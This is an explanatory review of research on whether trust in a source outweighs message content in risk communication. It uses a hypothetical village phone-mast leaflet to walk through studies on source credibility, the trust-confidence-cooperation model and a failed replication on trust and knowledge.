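# Trust in the messenger versus the content of the message in communicating hazards

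## What is the claim that the messenger matters more than the message?

Risk communication is the exchange of information about dangers to health, safety or the environment among the people who create those dangers, regulate them, study them and live with them. Examples include a government leaflet on radiation and a campaigner's warning about a pesticide. Psychologists and sociologists began studying the subject seriously during the disputes over nuclear power. A recurring idea in their work is that when people hear that something is dangerous or safe, their trust in the speaker shapes their response more than the information does.

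Hardly anyone would dispute the mild version of this claim, which is that effective communication depends on who is speaking as well as on what they say. *When people see me, they know me; they trust what I say*, a study of warnings about wildfire smoke, makes this point. The strong version is that the speaker matters more than what is said. If it is right, an agency whose leaflet has failed should look for someone else to sign it before trying to improve the wording. The evidence for the strong version is much harder to assess, partly because people who endorse it do not all mean the same thing.

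### A leaflet about a phone mast

A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a chemical, a disease or a technology. Risk perception is a person's judgement of how likely and how serious the harm would be. It also has an emotional side. Eggeling‐Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026), in *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, asked people how worried and afraid they felt about the radio waves from phones and masts, as well as how dangerous they thought phones were. Risk acceptance is the willingness to live with a hazard or support its use. It also depends on benefits, so a villager may think a phone mast is slightly dangerous and still want it for the reception.

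Phone masts are a useful case because many people worry about them even though researchers have not established any health risk from mobile communications. *Exposure Perception as a Key Indicator of Risk Perception and Acceptance* cites a survey in which 46% of people across 27 European countries were fairly or very concerned about the health effects of electromagnetic fields, ranging from 16% in Denmark to 81% in Greece.

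Suppose a phone company wants to build a mast at the edge of a village, and every household receives a one-page leaflet. According to the leaflet, radiation at the nearest house would be far below the legal limit, and studies have found no consistent harm at such levels, although some scientific questions remain open. Every copy has the same text, but some are signed by the phone company, some by the national health agency, which enforces the limit, and some by a residents' group. Few villagers can measure the radiation or evaluate the studies, but all have some opinion of whoever signed their leaflet.

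That opinion may be about source credibility or social trust. Source credibility is how believable a communicator seems, and researchers usually divide it into expertise and trustworthiness. Ordinary people seem to make a similar division. *Communicating about Environmental Risks*, a telephone survey of 3,129 residents of six American communities with toxic hazards, found that they regarded a source's credibility and its expertise as independent. Social trust concerns the people in charge of the hazard, whether or not they are saying anything. Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000), in *Salient value similarity, social trust, and risk/benefit perception*, define it as the willingness to rely on those responsible for decisions and actions in managing technology, the environment, medicine or public health and safety.

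The villagers can have social trust in the phone company, which would run the mast, and in the agency, which would inspect it. They may or may not find the residents' group believable, but it has no role in managing the mast, so they do not depend on it to keep the radiation down.

### Why researchers turned to trust

Officials at first attributed public opposition to a lack of facts. *Factors Affecting Risk Perception of Electromagnetic Waves From 5G Network Base Stations* describes how authorities once calculated how many deaths a hazard would cause, released the numbers and hoped that concern would fall. Even with the same estimates, experts and the public disagreed about the size of the risk. Quarrels over nuclear power, chemicals and, later, genetically modified food continued after the facts were released.

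In *The “Trust Gap” Hypothesis*, Priest, Bonfadelli and Rusanen (2003) used a 1999 European survey and a parallel American one from 2000, and found only weak relationships between people's knowledge or education and their support for biotechnology. If ignorance had been the main obstacle to accepting new technologies, better-informed people should have been clearly more favourable. Europeans and Americans did react differently to biotechnology, but Priest and colleagues attributed the difference to patterns in whom people trusted.

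Trust was also low. Renn and Levine (1991), in *Credibility and trust in risk communication*, brought the existing psychology and sociology of trust to the new field. Their companion paper, *Trust and Credibility in Risk Communication*, reports American polls from 1966 to 1976, in which confidence in Congress fell from 42% to 13% and confidence in medicine from 72% to 43%. Confidence in science fell less, from 46% to 37%.

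Renn and Levine also offered an explanation for why facts so seldom settled disputes. They built on earlier work by Steve Rayner and Robin Cantor to distinguish disputes about evidence from disputes about institutions (their record, and who bears the risk and who gets the benefit) and disputes about values and ways of life. Data and scientific findings can earn trust in a dispute about evidence, but Renn and Levine thought purely technical disputes were rare. In the village, a figure for radiation at the nearest house is a fair reply to a neighbour who is worried about cancer, but it doesn't address the concerns of one who wants to know why the mast is going up at the poorer end of the village, or one who thinks there is already too much wireless technology.

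### What makes a source credible

Renn and Levine divide trust in a communicator into five components: competence (technical expertise), objectivity (lack of bias), fairness (acknowledgement of all relevant points of view), consistency over time, and faith (the impression of good will). Each depends on how the audience perceives the source, so a communicator may be objective without being seen as objective.

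A source that is weak in one respect can make up for it with strength in another. The phone company stands to make money from the mast, so it will never look disinterested, but it can still look fair if it admits its interest and prints the villagers' objections next to its answers. Drawing on persuasion experiments, Renn and Levine report that an open intention to persuade usually works better than a hidden one, because an audience that cannot see what the speaker wants will suspect a hidden agenda. The residents' group has no laboratory, so it has to hope that its evident good will makes up for its doubtful competence. A lack of consistency is harder to make up for. A source can sometimes do without consistency, but persistent inconsistency destroys trust.

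Competence alone does not earn much trust. *Trust In The Government Low*, an Ipsos report on a British survey from the early 2000s, found that people's trust in scientists depended on who the scientists worked for. On genetically modified food, 67% trusted scientists working for universities and 63% trusted those working for environmental groups, while only 31% trusted the government itself to tell the truth.

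In this account, credibility depends mostly on a source's past conduct. Renn and Levine say that people have confidence in a source when it has not disappointed their trust over a long period, and that a source has credibility when many people share that confidence. Good communication therefore cannot make up for bad management. If the company's last mast exceeded the limit, a leaflet will not restore its credibility, and adding the health agency's signature may only damage the agency's credibility too. Later researchers distinguish trust from confidence differently. In the trust, confidence and cooperation model, an early form of which appears in *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model in the Applied Context* (2003), trust rests on shared values and confidence on past performance.

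Renn and Levine acknowledged weaknesses in their evidence. Most of the experiments used students in laboratories and covered a narrow range of topics, and many dated from the 1950s and 1960s, when people deferred more to experts. They offered the results as well-founded hypotheses. One of these, which goes back to Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss's work on persuasion, is that credible sources change people's opinions more than other sources do, but people learn no more from them. The signature on the leaflet might therefore determine whether villagers agree with it but have no effect on how much of it they remember.

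### Three claims that people run together

Someone who holds that trust matters more than information could have any of three claims in mind, and they need quite different evidence.

The most modest version of the claim is that people who trust the managers of a hazard see less risk in it. Surveys can test this association by asking people about both, and the answers do go together. Siegrist, Earle and colleagues (2005), in *Perception of Mobile Phone and Base Station Risks*, interviewed 1,015 people in Switzerland and found that those who trusted the authorities saw lower risks and greater benefits in phones, masts and power lines. Among the 2,169 people in Germany and Greece surveyed by Eggeling‐Böcker and colleagues, the correlation between trust in radiation authorities and perceived risk lay between −0.22 and −0.30, depending on the measure of risk. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024),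 in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, asked 1,070 people about 33 hazards, from bicycles to nuclear weapons, and found a correlation of −0.22. The association is real but not large. Squaring these correlations shows that between 5% and 9% of the variation in one answer goes along with variation in the other.

The shortcut claim is that people rely on trust most when they know little. *Decoding cooperation-oriented protective behavior amid public health crisis* describes trust as a heuristic that reduces mental effort. A villager who cannot judge a field strength, for example, can still judge the health agency. Testing the claim also requires a measure of knowledge, and the link between trust and perceived risk should be stronger among people who know less. Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich reported this pattern in 2000, from 90 students who rated 25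 hazards. When Pauer and colleagues repeated the study on their much larger sample, trust instead predicted perceived risk slightly better among people who felt well informed.

Strictly, the messenger claim is that changing the source of a message changes minds more than changing its content does. Testing this causal comparison requires an experiment that varies source and content separately and assigns them at random. For example, an experimenter could combine three signatures with two texts, one reassuring and one that dwells on the open questions, to make six leaflets. The experimenter could then compare how much perceived risk changes when only the signature differs with how much it changes when only the text does.

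Even then, whether the messenger matters "more" depends on how much the messengers and the messages in the comparison differ. An experimenter could favour the messenger by comparing a phone company with a health agency while using two texts that differ by only a sentence, or favour the message by using very different texts and similar messengers.

Eggeling‐Böcker and colleagues varied only the message. All their participants read a text from a fictitious radiation protection agency for their own country. Some got basic information only, and others also got tips on reducing their exposure. The tips raised ratings of how dangerous phones are without precautions from 3.90 to 4.26 on a seven-point scale, but did not significantly change worry or trust. Everyone in a given country read a text from the same agency, so the experiment could not test whether a different messenger would have mattered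 more.

The association claim, which has the best support of the three, does not establish the messenger claim. Villagers who trust the health agency may think the mast is safe because they expect the agency to inspect it, even if they have read nothing it has written. In that case social trust lowers perceived risk without any message, and changing who signs the leaflet might have no effect. Perceived risk may also influence trust. Someone who likes new technology may decide that the mast is harmless, and then that the people who agree must be honest. Or a third factor, such as being generally comfortable with authority, may produce both trust and low perceived risk. A survey of trust and perceived risk also doesn't measure the effect of changing the text, so it can't show whether the messenger matters more than the content.

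People's attitudes to a hazard may shape their trust in the messenger, rather than the reverse. Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl (2003), in *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods*, ran an experiment similar to the leaflet example with 1,405 consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. They measured attitudes to genetic modification, then handed out information about modified beer or yoghurt under the name of an industry association, a consumer organisation or a government source. Neither the type of information nor people's view of its source changed attitudes much. Trust seemed to follow from the attitudes people already held. It would be rash to generalise from one experiment on one contentious technology to every hazard, but this one shows that trust and attitudes can be linked even when the messenger has almost no influence. Siegrist (2021),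 in *Trust and Risk Perception*, a literature review, concludes that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the people asked, and that most of the studies are surveys, which provide limited information about causes.

### Reassurance and warning

All three claims are usually about reassurance, where a source says that a hazard is tolerable and trust in that source lowers perceived risk. Trust should raise perceived risk when the source warns that the hazard is serious. If the health agency's leaflet advised the village to keep children away from the mast, the villagers who trusted the agency most would presumably be the most alarmed.

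Both patterns appeared in one population after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. *Risk Perception and Anxiety Regarding Radiation after the 2011 Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident* reviews a study which found that people who trusted information from the central government dreaded radiation less than those who did not. People who trusted friends or researchers they followed online dreaded it more.

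Evidence from plainer warnings points the same way, but it is weaker than it looks. *The influence of disaster knowledge, official trust, and sources of warning information* surveyed people in typhoon-prone parts of China and found that those who trusted officials more also saw more risk. But almost all respondents had been through a typhoon in the previous six months, and satisfaction with the government's response may account for some of the trust. *Behavioral Changes After the COVID-19 Lockdown in Italy* found that confidence in scientists and the government was higher among people who perceived more risk, but lower in the areas with the most contagion. Neither survey can separate the effect of a trusted warning from the effect of living through the danger.

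Another difficulty is that the same institution may both warn of a hazard and manage it. *Public perceptions about climate change mitigation in British Columbia's forest sector* notes that perceived risk may rise when people realise that experts are worried about climate change. It also cites a study in which trust in scientists lowered perceived risk, because people expected the scientists to find technical solutions. Those people may well have believed the warning, but they also believed that somebody competent was dealing with the hazard.

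Most of the research is about reassuring people. *Are climate change perceptions related with plastic policy support* notes that many of the studies deal with the acceptance of nuclear power, where the usual finding is that trust lowers perceived risk and raises acceptance. A method that reassures people living near a reactor may not work for someone trying to raise an alarm. If the residents' group came to believe that the mast was dangerous, it would be asking the village to worry and to give up better reception, and it could not back its warning with inspections or safeguards of its own.

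## How do people decide whom to trust about a hazard?

In 1995 the American psychologists Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich argued that people trust those who seem to share their values. On this account, two villagers can agree about the phone company's conduct, yet that conduct may win over one and put off the other. Renn and Levine's components of credibility, such as competence and fairness, would not explain this difference on their own, because almost anyone would want those qualities in a source.

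### Shared values

The values that matter are those that bear on the decision, which researchers call salient values. They are the goals a person thinks should guide the decision and the means she would accept. A villager concerned mainly about the school beside the site wants to know whether the company puts children ahead of coverage, but she doesn't need to know its views on taxation. Value similarity is her judgement that the company shares her salient values.

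If the people in charge of a hazard want what a member of the public wants, they will probably decide as that person would with their knowledge. *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model in the Applied Context* similarly describes trust as based on a judgement that the other person would act as one would oneself. This also explains how a well-qualified official can fail to win people over. They may accept that the official knows the subject but suspect that he or she is using that knowledge to serve somebody else's ends.

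Earle and Cvetkovich tested the idea in two questionnaire studies, published in 1999, about an agency that managed nuclear waste. Their scale included items on whether the agency shared the respondent's goals, thought like the respondent and supported the respondent's views. *Trust in motives, trust in competence* (Twyman, Harvey and Harries, 2008) reports that the correlation between value similarity and trust was 0.66 in one study and 0.68 in the other. These correlations are far stronger than those of −0.22 to −0.30 that the larger surveys found between trust and perceived risk. Part of their strength probably comes from the scale's wording. One item runs from "acts as I would" to "acts against me", and someone who has just said that she trusts an agency is very unlikely to choose the second.

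In 2000 Siegrist and colleagues extended the account from trust to perceptions of the hazard itself. They proposed that shared values produce social trust, which in turn raises perceived benefits and lowers perceived risks. They surveyed students at the University of Zurich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener, and the answers fitted this causal model very well for all three.

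The survey also suggested that trust partly explains why people who think a technology is risky tend to see little benefit in it, even though a pesticide, for example, can be both dangerous and useful. When Siegrist and colleagues accounted for differences in trust, the link between perceived risk and perceived benefit shrank. A student who distrusted the pesticide industry may have doubted both its safety assurances and its claims about harvests.

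### The trust, confidence and cooperation model

Shared values cannot fully explain whom people trust, because people rely on many organisations whose values they have never thought about. Few airline passengers know what the airline's managers care about. They board because planes rarely crash and inspectors check them. The TCC model, which Earle and Michael Siegrist developed with Heinz Gutscher, adds this second route to cooperation. *On the Relation Between Trust and Fairness in Environmental Risk Management* (Earle and Siegrist, 2008) explains how the two routes fit together.

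Suppose the phone company has applied to build its mast, and a villager has to decide whether to object. She knows that the company has offered to pay for a more expensive site further from the school. Earle and Siegrist call this morality information, which shows what the company values. She also knows that the company's mast in the next valley has stayed below the legal limit for ten years. This is performance information, which shows how things have turned out. One could also collect it about a machine, which has no values.

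The villager infers from the offer of a different site that the company cares about the school as she does, and this similarity in values produces trust. She also has confidence, because the company's record in the next valley leads her to expect that the new mast will stay below the limit too. Rules can also produce confidence, so it would help if she knew that the health agency inspected every mast and could shut one down. Trust and confidence both make her readier to cooperate, which here means letting the mast go up without objecting, but in other settings might mean supporting a policy or buying a product. A villager with no opinion of the company's values could still accept the mast because the inspections are strict, and another could accept it because the company seems to be on the village's side, without asking about its record.

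Trust also affects how people interpret a company's record. If the mast in the next valley once exceeded the limit for an afternoon, a villager who believes that the company shares her concern for the school will probably see a fault that the engineers fixed, while her neighbour, who believes that it cares only about money, will see the one time somebody caught it. He can also dismiss a spotless record if the company took the measurements. Earle and Siegrist even claim that where there is distrust, a good process cannot produce confidence or cooperation.

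The model's claim that judgements about morals govern judgements about performance is based on psychological experiments on how people form impressions of each other, in which information about morality tended to outweigh information about performance. This also makes some practical sense, because skill helps people get what they want, and whether that is good for others depends on what they want. If the neighbour thinks that the company is hiding something, evidence that it employs excellent engineers and lawyers may well worry him more.

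Earle and Siegrist see the same pattern in American research on gun ownership. Researchers who favour ownership are not persuaded by evidence from researchers who oppose it, and vice versa, even though both groups assess evidence professionally. If the model is right, the measurements in the village leaflet will mostly influence people who already trust whoever signed it, or at least have no reason to distrust them.

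### What the surveys found

*Test of a Trust and Confidence Model in the Applied Context* reports the first large test of the model, a 2002 telephone survey of 1,313 Swiss residents aged 18 to 74 about electromagnetic fields. Cooperation here included accepting such fields in one's own neighbourhood. The analysis used structural equation modelling, in which researchers propose which attitudes influence which others, estimate the strength of each influence and check how closely the result reproduces the correlations in the answers. After minor modifications the model fitted the data very well, and both trust and confidence contributed to cooperation.

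The results for confidence were not quite as expected. Twyman and colleagues report that past performance was only weakly linked to confidence, and that social trust affected confidence directly. The Swiss team's explanation was that most respondents knew too little about electromagnetic fields to judge anybody's record. This seems plausible for the village too. Few people can name a phone mast that performed well or badly, so they might judge the company's competence by whether they think it is on their side.

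In 2006, Earle and Siegrist tested this explanation by asking about one familiar and one unfamiliar risk. For the familiar risk, past performance was more closely linked to confidence, as they expected. For the unfamiliar risk, the link from confidence to cooperation was weak. Twyman and colleagues regard these as a few anomalies in a literature that generally supports the model. That seems fair for the broad distinction between trust and confidence, but the model's individual links seem less secure, since a different one was weak each time.

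Even a perfectly fitting model would not show the direction of influence if the survey asked about everything in one sitting. Suppose that shared values increase trust and trust reduces perceived risk, with a correlation of 0.6 between values and trust and −0.5 between trust and perceived risk. If values affect perceived risk only through trust, the correlation between values and perceived risk should be 0.6 × −0.5, or −0.3. The predicted correlation is the same if the chain is reversed, so that fear of the mast makes a villager distrust the company and her distrust persuades her that it does not share her values. The experiment on genetically modified food by Frewer and colleagues suggests that the influence sometimes does run in this reverse direction.

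*Trust in Risk Management*, a 2010 review by Earle, compared the risk studies with work on trust in other fields, where researchers had independently drawn a similar distinction. They separated relational trust, which comes from the relationship between the two parties, from calculative trust, which comes from the other party's past behaviour or from constraints on its future behaviour. Earle calls the first trust and the second confidence, and found that most of the risk studies were at least partly consistent with the distinction. The agreement across fields is reassuring, but partial consistency is a weak standard, and a study can meet it without showing that either kind of trust changes what people do.

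### Two advisers and a list of death rates

Twyman and colleagues, three psychologists at University College London, tested the model with an experiment instead. They asked 152 students to estimate how many people die each year from each of 32 activities, including hang-gliding, mining, travelling by bus and taking heroin. Before giving each estimate, the students saw one from an adviser at a government agency and one from an adviser at a consumer organisation.

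The experimenters generated each adviser's figures by adding random error to a notional true rate, with a standard deviation of 5% of that rate for the better adviser and 20% for the worse one. Neither adviser was biased upwards or downwards. The government agency was the better adviser for half the students and the consumer organisation for the other half. During the first 16 activities, the students saw the true rate after each answer, so they could learn which adviser to rely on. They got no feedback during the other 16.

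The other factor was shared values. Before starting, the students said whether they agreed with five statements, such as that money matters more than most things and that being sociable is good. A text beside each adviser's photograph then described the adviser's values. One adviser had given the same answers as the student to all five statements, and the other had given the opposite answer to every one. The descriptions had the intended effect, as students rated the similarity of the like-minded advisers at 5.54 and of the others at 3.29 on the seven-point scale that Earle and Cvetkovich had developed. In the photographs, one adviser matched the student's sex and age group (under or over 30), and the other matched neither.

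The experiment measured trust in two ways, because the philosopher Onora O'Neill had argued that people may say they distrust somebody and rely on them anyway. For stated trust, students rated both kinds of organisation at the end, and the score was the better adviser's rating divided by the sum of the two ratings. Revealed trust came from the estimates themselves, using a formula that Twyman and colleagues give as follows:

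revealed trust = |estimate − worse adviser's figure| ÷ (|estimate − worse adviser's figure| + |estimate − better adviser's figure|)

If the better adviser said 10 deaths per million, the worse adviser said 14 and the student settled on 11, the student's estimate would be 3 away from the worse adviser's and 1 away from the better adviser's, giving a score of 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75. An estimate of 12, halfway between the two, would score 0.5. On both measures, 0.5 means equal trust in the two advisers, and a higher score means more trust in the better one.

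Students favoured the better adviser. When this was the government agency, stated trust averaged 0.57 and revealed trust 0.61. When it was the consumer organisation, the averages were 0.55 and 0.58. Students also put more trust in advisers who shared their values, a statistically significant difference that accounted for about 6% of the variation the other factors left unexplained (F(1, 143) = 9.29). Advisers of the same sex and age group as the student had a smaller advantage (F = 5.62).

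This is better evidence than a questionnaire can provide, because the experimenters decided which adviser would be like-minded, so the students' opinions of the hazards cannot have produced the similarity. The values also had strikingly little to do with the task, since somebody's opinion of sociability doesn't show whether they know the death rate for hang-gliding. The advisers were only supplying numbers, so the usual argument for trusting like-minded people, that they will pursue the goals one would pursue oneself, hardly applies. The students seem to have treated similarity as a general sign of reliability, or perhaps they just found it easier to listen to people like themselves.

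The students also made less use of the accuracy information than they could have. When an estimate lies between the two advisers' figures, the revealed trust score equals the weight the student gave the better adviser. The best way to combine two unbiased figures with independent errors is to weight each by the inverse of its variance. With errors of 5% and 20%, this gives the better adviser a weight of about 0.94, but the students' average was around 0.6, not far from equal weighting. Sixteen rounds of feedback is not much to learn from, but it gave the students a clearer record of the advisers' accuracy than a villager will ever have of a phone company's.

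Revealed trust was significantly higher than stated trust, so students relied on the better adviser more than their ratings implied. Twyman and colleagues offer two explanations. People may place their trust by intuition, with limited insight into what they are doing. Alternatively, the ratings may be a poorer measurement, because they came from five questions answered from memory, while the estimates of revealed trust came from 16 separate judgements. The rating questions also asked about government agencies and consumer organisations in general, so some students may have been thinking of organisations they knew from the news. Either way, most research in this field asks people whom they trust, which is an imperfect guide to whom they will rely on.

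Twyman and colleagues also reported that accuracy and shared values did not interact, so each had its effect regardless of the other. This supports the idea of two separate routes. It also counts against the idea that values govern how people read performance, because mistakes should then have reduced trust less when the adviser was like-minded.

The design was not well suited to settling that question, however. Every student compared an accurate adviser with an inaccurate one, and only one of the two was like-minded. No student compared two like-minded advisers, one accurate and one inaccurate, which would have shown how much inaccuracy reduces trust in a like-minded adviser. The analysis scored how far students preferred one adviser to the other. If students forgave like-minded advisers for being inaccurate, this would have appeared in the scores as a slightly larger effect of values and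 a slightly smaller effect of accuracy. It is therefore still unclear whether people excuse bad performance by advisers who share their values. The participants were also mostly women of about 19 estimating numbers on a computer, with no stake in the hazards or history with the advisers.

### When the issue is morally important

In another 2008 article, *Trust, Confidence and Cooperation model*, Earle and Siegrist propose that which of the two routes people take depends mainly on how morally important the issue is to them and how familiar they are with it. They had reviewed the existing studies with Gutscher and found that the strength of the relation between trust and perceived risk varied with the context. The studies supported neither the view that the relation is strong nor the view that trust hardly matters. Familiarity should matter because people need some knowledge to judge a record,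 though the evidence that knowledge weakens the influence of trust is mixed.

Earle and Siegrist tested the role of moral importance in their study of trust and fairness, using postal questionnaires returned by 525 people in Washington State and 759 in German-speaking Switzerland. The Americans read about officials managing either the depletion of natural resources such as fish stocks and forests, which people in a pilot study had rated as fairly important to them personally, or the medical use of X-rays and radiation therapy, which they had rated as unimportant. In some versions the officials consulted the public, and in others they relied on experts for efficiency. The officials then decided either to tighten controls on the hazard or to keep them to a minimum. In the model, the decision shows what the officials value, while the procedure is the kind of rule that should produce confidence.

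Average trust in the officials, on a five-point scale, came out as follows in Washington State:

| Issue | Procedure | Tighter controls | Minimal controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depletion of natural resources | Public consulted | 3.22 | 2.64 |
| Depletion of natural resources | Experts only | 3.14 | 2.58 |
| Medical radiation | Public consulted | 3.82 | 4.03 |
| Medical radiation | Experts only | 3.70 | 3.75 |

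On natural resources, trust depended on what the officials decided, which accounted for about 10% of the variation in trust. Consulting the public made no detectable difference. On medical radiation, consultation had a small effect, accounting for about 2% of the variation, and the decision itself had no significant effect.

The two American issues differ in many ways besides moral importance, so the Swiss questionnaire covered only one issue, genetically modified food, and divided people by how much it mattered to them. Among those who cared most, average trust scores were 3.41 and 3.26 for officials who tightened controls, depending on the procedure, and 2.72 and 2.75 for officials who kept controls to a minimum. Among those who cared less, all the averages were between 3.20 and 3.40.

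There is good evidence that people who care about an issue judge officials by what they decide. There is much weaker evidence that a good procedure earns trust when people care less. The effect in Washington State was small, and in Switzerland the procedure had no overall effect on trust. This may be because the study materials did not make the procedures different enough. In the American pilot study, students rated the fair procedure 3.39 out of five for fairness and the unfair one 2.83. People may also have trusted officials for making the decision they wanted, without considering the officials' values.

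The theory is hard to apply to a phone mast. In the American pilot study, students rated electromagnetic fields from power lines the least personally important of 12 issues, at 1.88 out of five, and car accidents the most important, at 3.34. So the record ought to count for most people, but most people don't know it, and those students were not living next to a proposed mast. Most people in a village would probably be content with a decent inspection report, but the meeting will probably be attended by the few who see the mast as a moral matter.

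### Competence, care and honesty

In a rival account, people look for good qualities in a source more than for similarity to themselves. These qualities are competence, care for the people at risk, and honesty. They are close to Renn and Levine's list and overlap with the TCC model, in which competence is part of confidence, and care and honesty are evidence of values. This overlap makes the two accounts hard to separate, because a company that cares about the village's children also shares a value with their parents.

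*An empirical test of competing theories of hazard-related trust* (Allum, 2007) examined several dimensions of people's trust in the scientists who develop genetically modified food, and how these related to the risk people saw in the food. Shared values mattered most, but judgements of the scientists' technical competence were also important. The result favours the value similarity account, though not as a complete explanation, and it fits a model with two routes.

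Like the Swiss surveys, the study used structural equation modelling, so it has the same difficulty establishing cause and effect. Allum had argued in an earlier doctoral thesis on gene technology in Britain, *Risk, social trust and knowledge* (2005), that what researchers call risk perception of controversial technologies may just be one kind of social attitude. If so, a finding that shared values predict perceived risk could mean little more than that people's attitudes are consistent with one another.

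Researchers outside the study of hazards also disagree about whether character matters more than competence. *When does competence matter* (Zheng et al., 2023) reports that social psychologists generally hold that signs of character outweigh signs of competence, whereas many trust researchers regard competence as the main contributor to trust. Which matters more may depend on what people are relying on someone for. Competence may matter more to a patient choosing a surgeon than to a villager dealing with a phone company, because the patient can usually assume good intentions and the villager can't.

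The accounts disagree most clearly about people whose own values are not especially admirable. If people trust those who are like them, a selfish villager should trust a selfish company, but if they want care and honesty, he should prefer a company that is better than he is. In *Are we on the same page?*, Palomo Vélez, Perlaviciute and colleagues (2024) studied trust in energy institutions and found results closer to the second account. People trusted an institution more when they thought it cared more about nature than they did, and when they expected it to be less egoistic.

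Oddly, perceived value similarity was higher in these cases too. People apparently describe an institution as sharing their values when it lives up to those values better than they do themselves, so they may not be using "similar" in quite the sense the theory requires. The phone company might therefore earn the parents' trust by being more careful about the school than they would have asked it to be, without having to resemble them in any other way.

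Recent British evidence fits either account. *Trust in scientists* (Duffy, Cohen and Morini, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 adults, 63% of whom had high trust in scientists. Trust depended less on whether people thought scientists were experts than on whether they felt that scientists were "on the side of people like them". According to Times Higher Education's *Reform UK voters feel scientists are not ‘on their side’*, 71% of Green supporters felt this, as did 60% of Labour supporters, 50% of Conservatives and 32% of supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. Reform supporters who say that scientists are not on their side may mean that scientists don't share their values, or that scientists don't care what happens to people like them. Scientists would find it difficult to address the first complaint, but they might answer the second by showing that they do care.

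## Does trust stand in for knowledge when a technology is new?

A person who understands a hazard may have little need to trust anyone about it. A radio engineer living in the village could measure the mast's emissions himself and ignore who signed the leaflet. In *Perception of Hazards*, Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000) argued for a strict version of the claim that people use trust as a shortcut. They argued that trust in the authorities managing a hazard determines how much risk and benefit people see in it when they know little about it, but is unrelated to either judgement when they have personal knowledge of it.

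The correlation between trust and perceived risk should therefore be strong for unfamiliar hazards, which include most new technologies, and close to zero for familiar ones.

### Why relying on trust can be sensible

Checking the facts about a hazard takes time and often needs training or equipment, so nobody can check them all. Shepherd and Kay, in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, cite a 2009 survey in which nearly 40% of respondents could not identify a fossil fuel, although 89% worried about rising fuel costs. They point out that people already leave their health to doctors and their buildings to engineers. Sailer, Stadler and colleagues (2021), in *Science knowledge and trust in medicine affect individuals’ behavior in pandemic crises*, treat working out which experts to believe as a form of scientific reasoning, alongside reasoning from the evidence. Judging the experts is often easier,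 since a villager can find out who pays the inspectors in an afternoon but would need much longer to learn the biology of radio waves.

An invented example shows why trust might matter less to someone with knowledge. Suppose the health agency says that the mast's radiation is 2% of the legal limit. A villager who has never thought about masts would have guessed 50%. If she trusts the agency enough to give its figure nine-tenths of the weight and her own guess one-tenth, her estimate is 6.8%. If she trusts it less and weights the two equally, her estimate is 26%. The engineer has measured 3% himself, so the same two levels of trust give him estimates of 2.1% and 2.5%. The difference in trust changes her estimate by about 19 percentage points and his by less than half a point.

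The example works because it concerns a quantity that the engineer can measure today. His measurements can't show him whether the company will raise the power next year, or whether the agency would notice. When the danger depends on how people will run a technology, an expert has as much reason as anyone to care who is in charge, and may know better than most what could go wrong.

### The original study

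Siegrist and Cvetkovich's 91 participants (90 in later accounts) rated each of the 25 hazards for risk, benefit, their trust in the managing authorities and their own knowledge. As predicted, trust correlated strongly with perceived risk for hazards people felt they knew little about, but not significantly for those they felt they knew well. The same pattern held for trust and perceived benefit.

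With a sample of only 91 people, a correlation must reach about 0.21 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation for a familiar hazard were 0.2, a study of this size would find no significant correlation about half the time, so that result is weak evidence that trust had stopped mattering. The small sample is a less likely explanation for the strong correlations for unfamiliar hazards, although each would also have had a margin of error of around 0.2 in either direction.

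Familiar and unfamiliar hazards can also differ in how much control people have over them. People know a lot about bicycles and decide for themselves how to ride them, but they know little about nuclear power and have no say in how a reactor runs. If trust matters more for one than the other, either knowledge or control could explain why.

### The replication

Pauer and colleagues repeated the study in 2022. Of their 1,070 participants, 446 were recruited in the United States through an online platform, and the rest were students in Germany and the Netherlands. Participants answered almost the same questions about the original 25 hazards and eight more, producing 35,310 sets of ratings. The researchers registered their main analysis in advance, so they could not choose it after seeing the results. They cite artificial intelligence in their abstract as an example of a complex risk, but it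 was not among the 33 hazards, and the closest was social media.

The hazards varied widely in familiarity, with participants rating their own knowledge on a seven-point scale at 5.77 for smoking and 2.24 for the pesticide DDT. If people relied on trust when they lacked knowledge, this range should have been wide enough for the study to detect it.

Since each person rated 33 hazards, the researchers used a multilevel model, which accounts for the fact that some people tend to see more danger than others and some hazards frighten almost everybody. They measured each rating against that person's own average. The coefficients below give the change in perceived risk or benefit, in standard deviations, when trust rises by one standard deviation. "Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above average knowledge.

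| Judgement | Low knowledge | Average knowledge | High knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | −0.15 | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Perceived benefit | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

According to the original hypothesis, the coefficients in the right-hand column should be close to zero. Instead, the coefficient for perceived risk is slightly further from zero than at low knowledge (the interaction was −0.02, p = 0.003). For perceived benefit, knowledge made no significant difference. The results also went against the original hypothesis when the researchers used only the first 25 hazards, copied the original correlation method, or controlled for age, gender, education and political views. They found the same reversal for risk when they measured trust by whether people thought the authorities wanted to prevent harm, rather than by confidence in the authorities.

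The reversal is too small to support much of a conclusion. Most studies would not detect a difference between −0.15 and −0.18, and it has no obvious practical importance. The stronger evidence against the hypothesis is that the link between trust and perceived risk was no weaker where people felt they knew a lot.

Asteroid impacts showed the pattern that Siegrist and Cvetkovich predicted, and bicycles showed the opposite. Pauer and colleagues looked at how distant a hazard felt, how often people encountered it and how often they heard about it, but found no general condition under which the prediction held. Warnings from trusted authorities do not seem to explain the failed replication either, because the reversed pattern also appeared for microwave ovens and police actions, which authorities rarely warn anyone about.

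Pauer and colleagues suggest that the original result may have been a false positive from a small sample, or that people have changed since 2000 because they can now look up hazards online and may have become overconfident in their own judgement. The second explanation is possible, but the only evidence for it is the failed replication, and the small sample is enough to explain the discrepancy. A limitation of both studies is that they asked people how much they thought they knew, so a villager who had watched three alarming videos about phone masts might rate her knowledge six out of seven.

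### Control instead of knowledge

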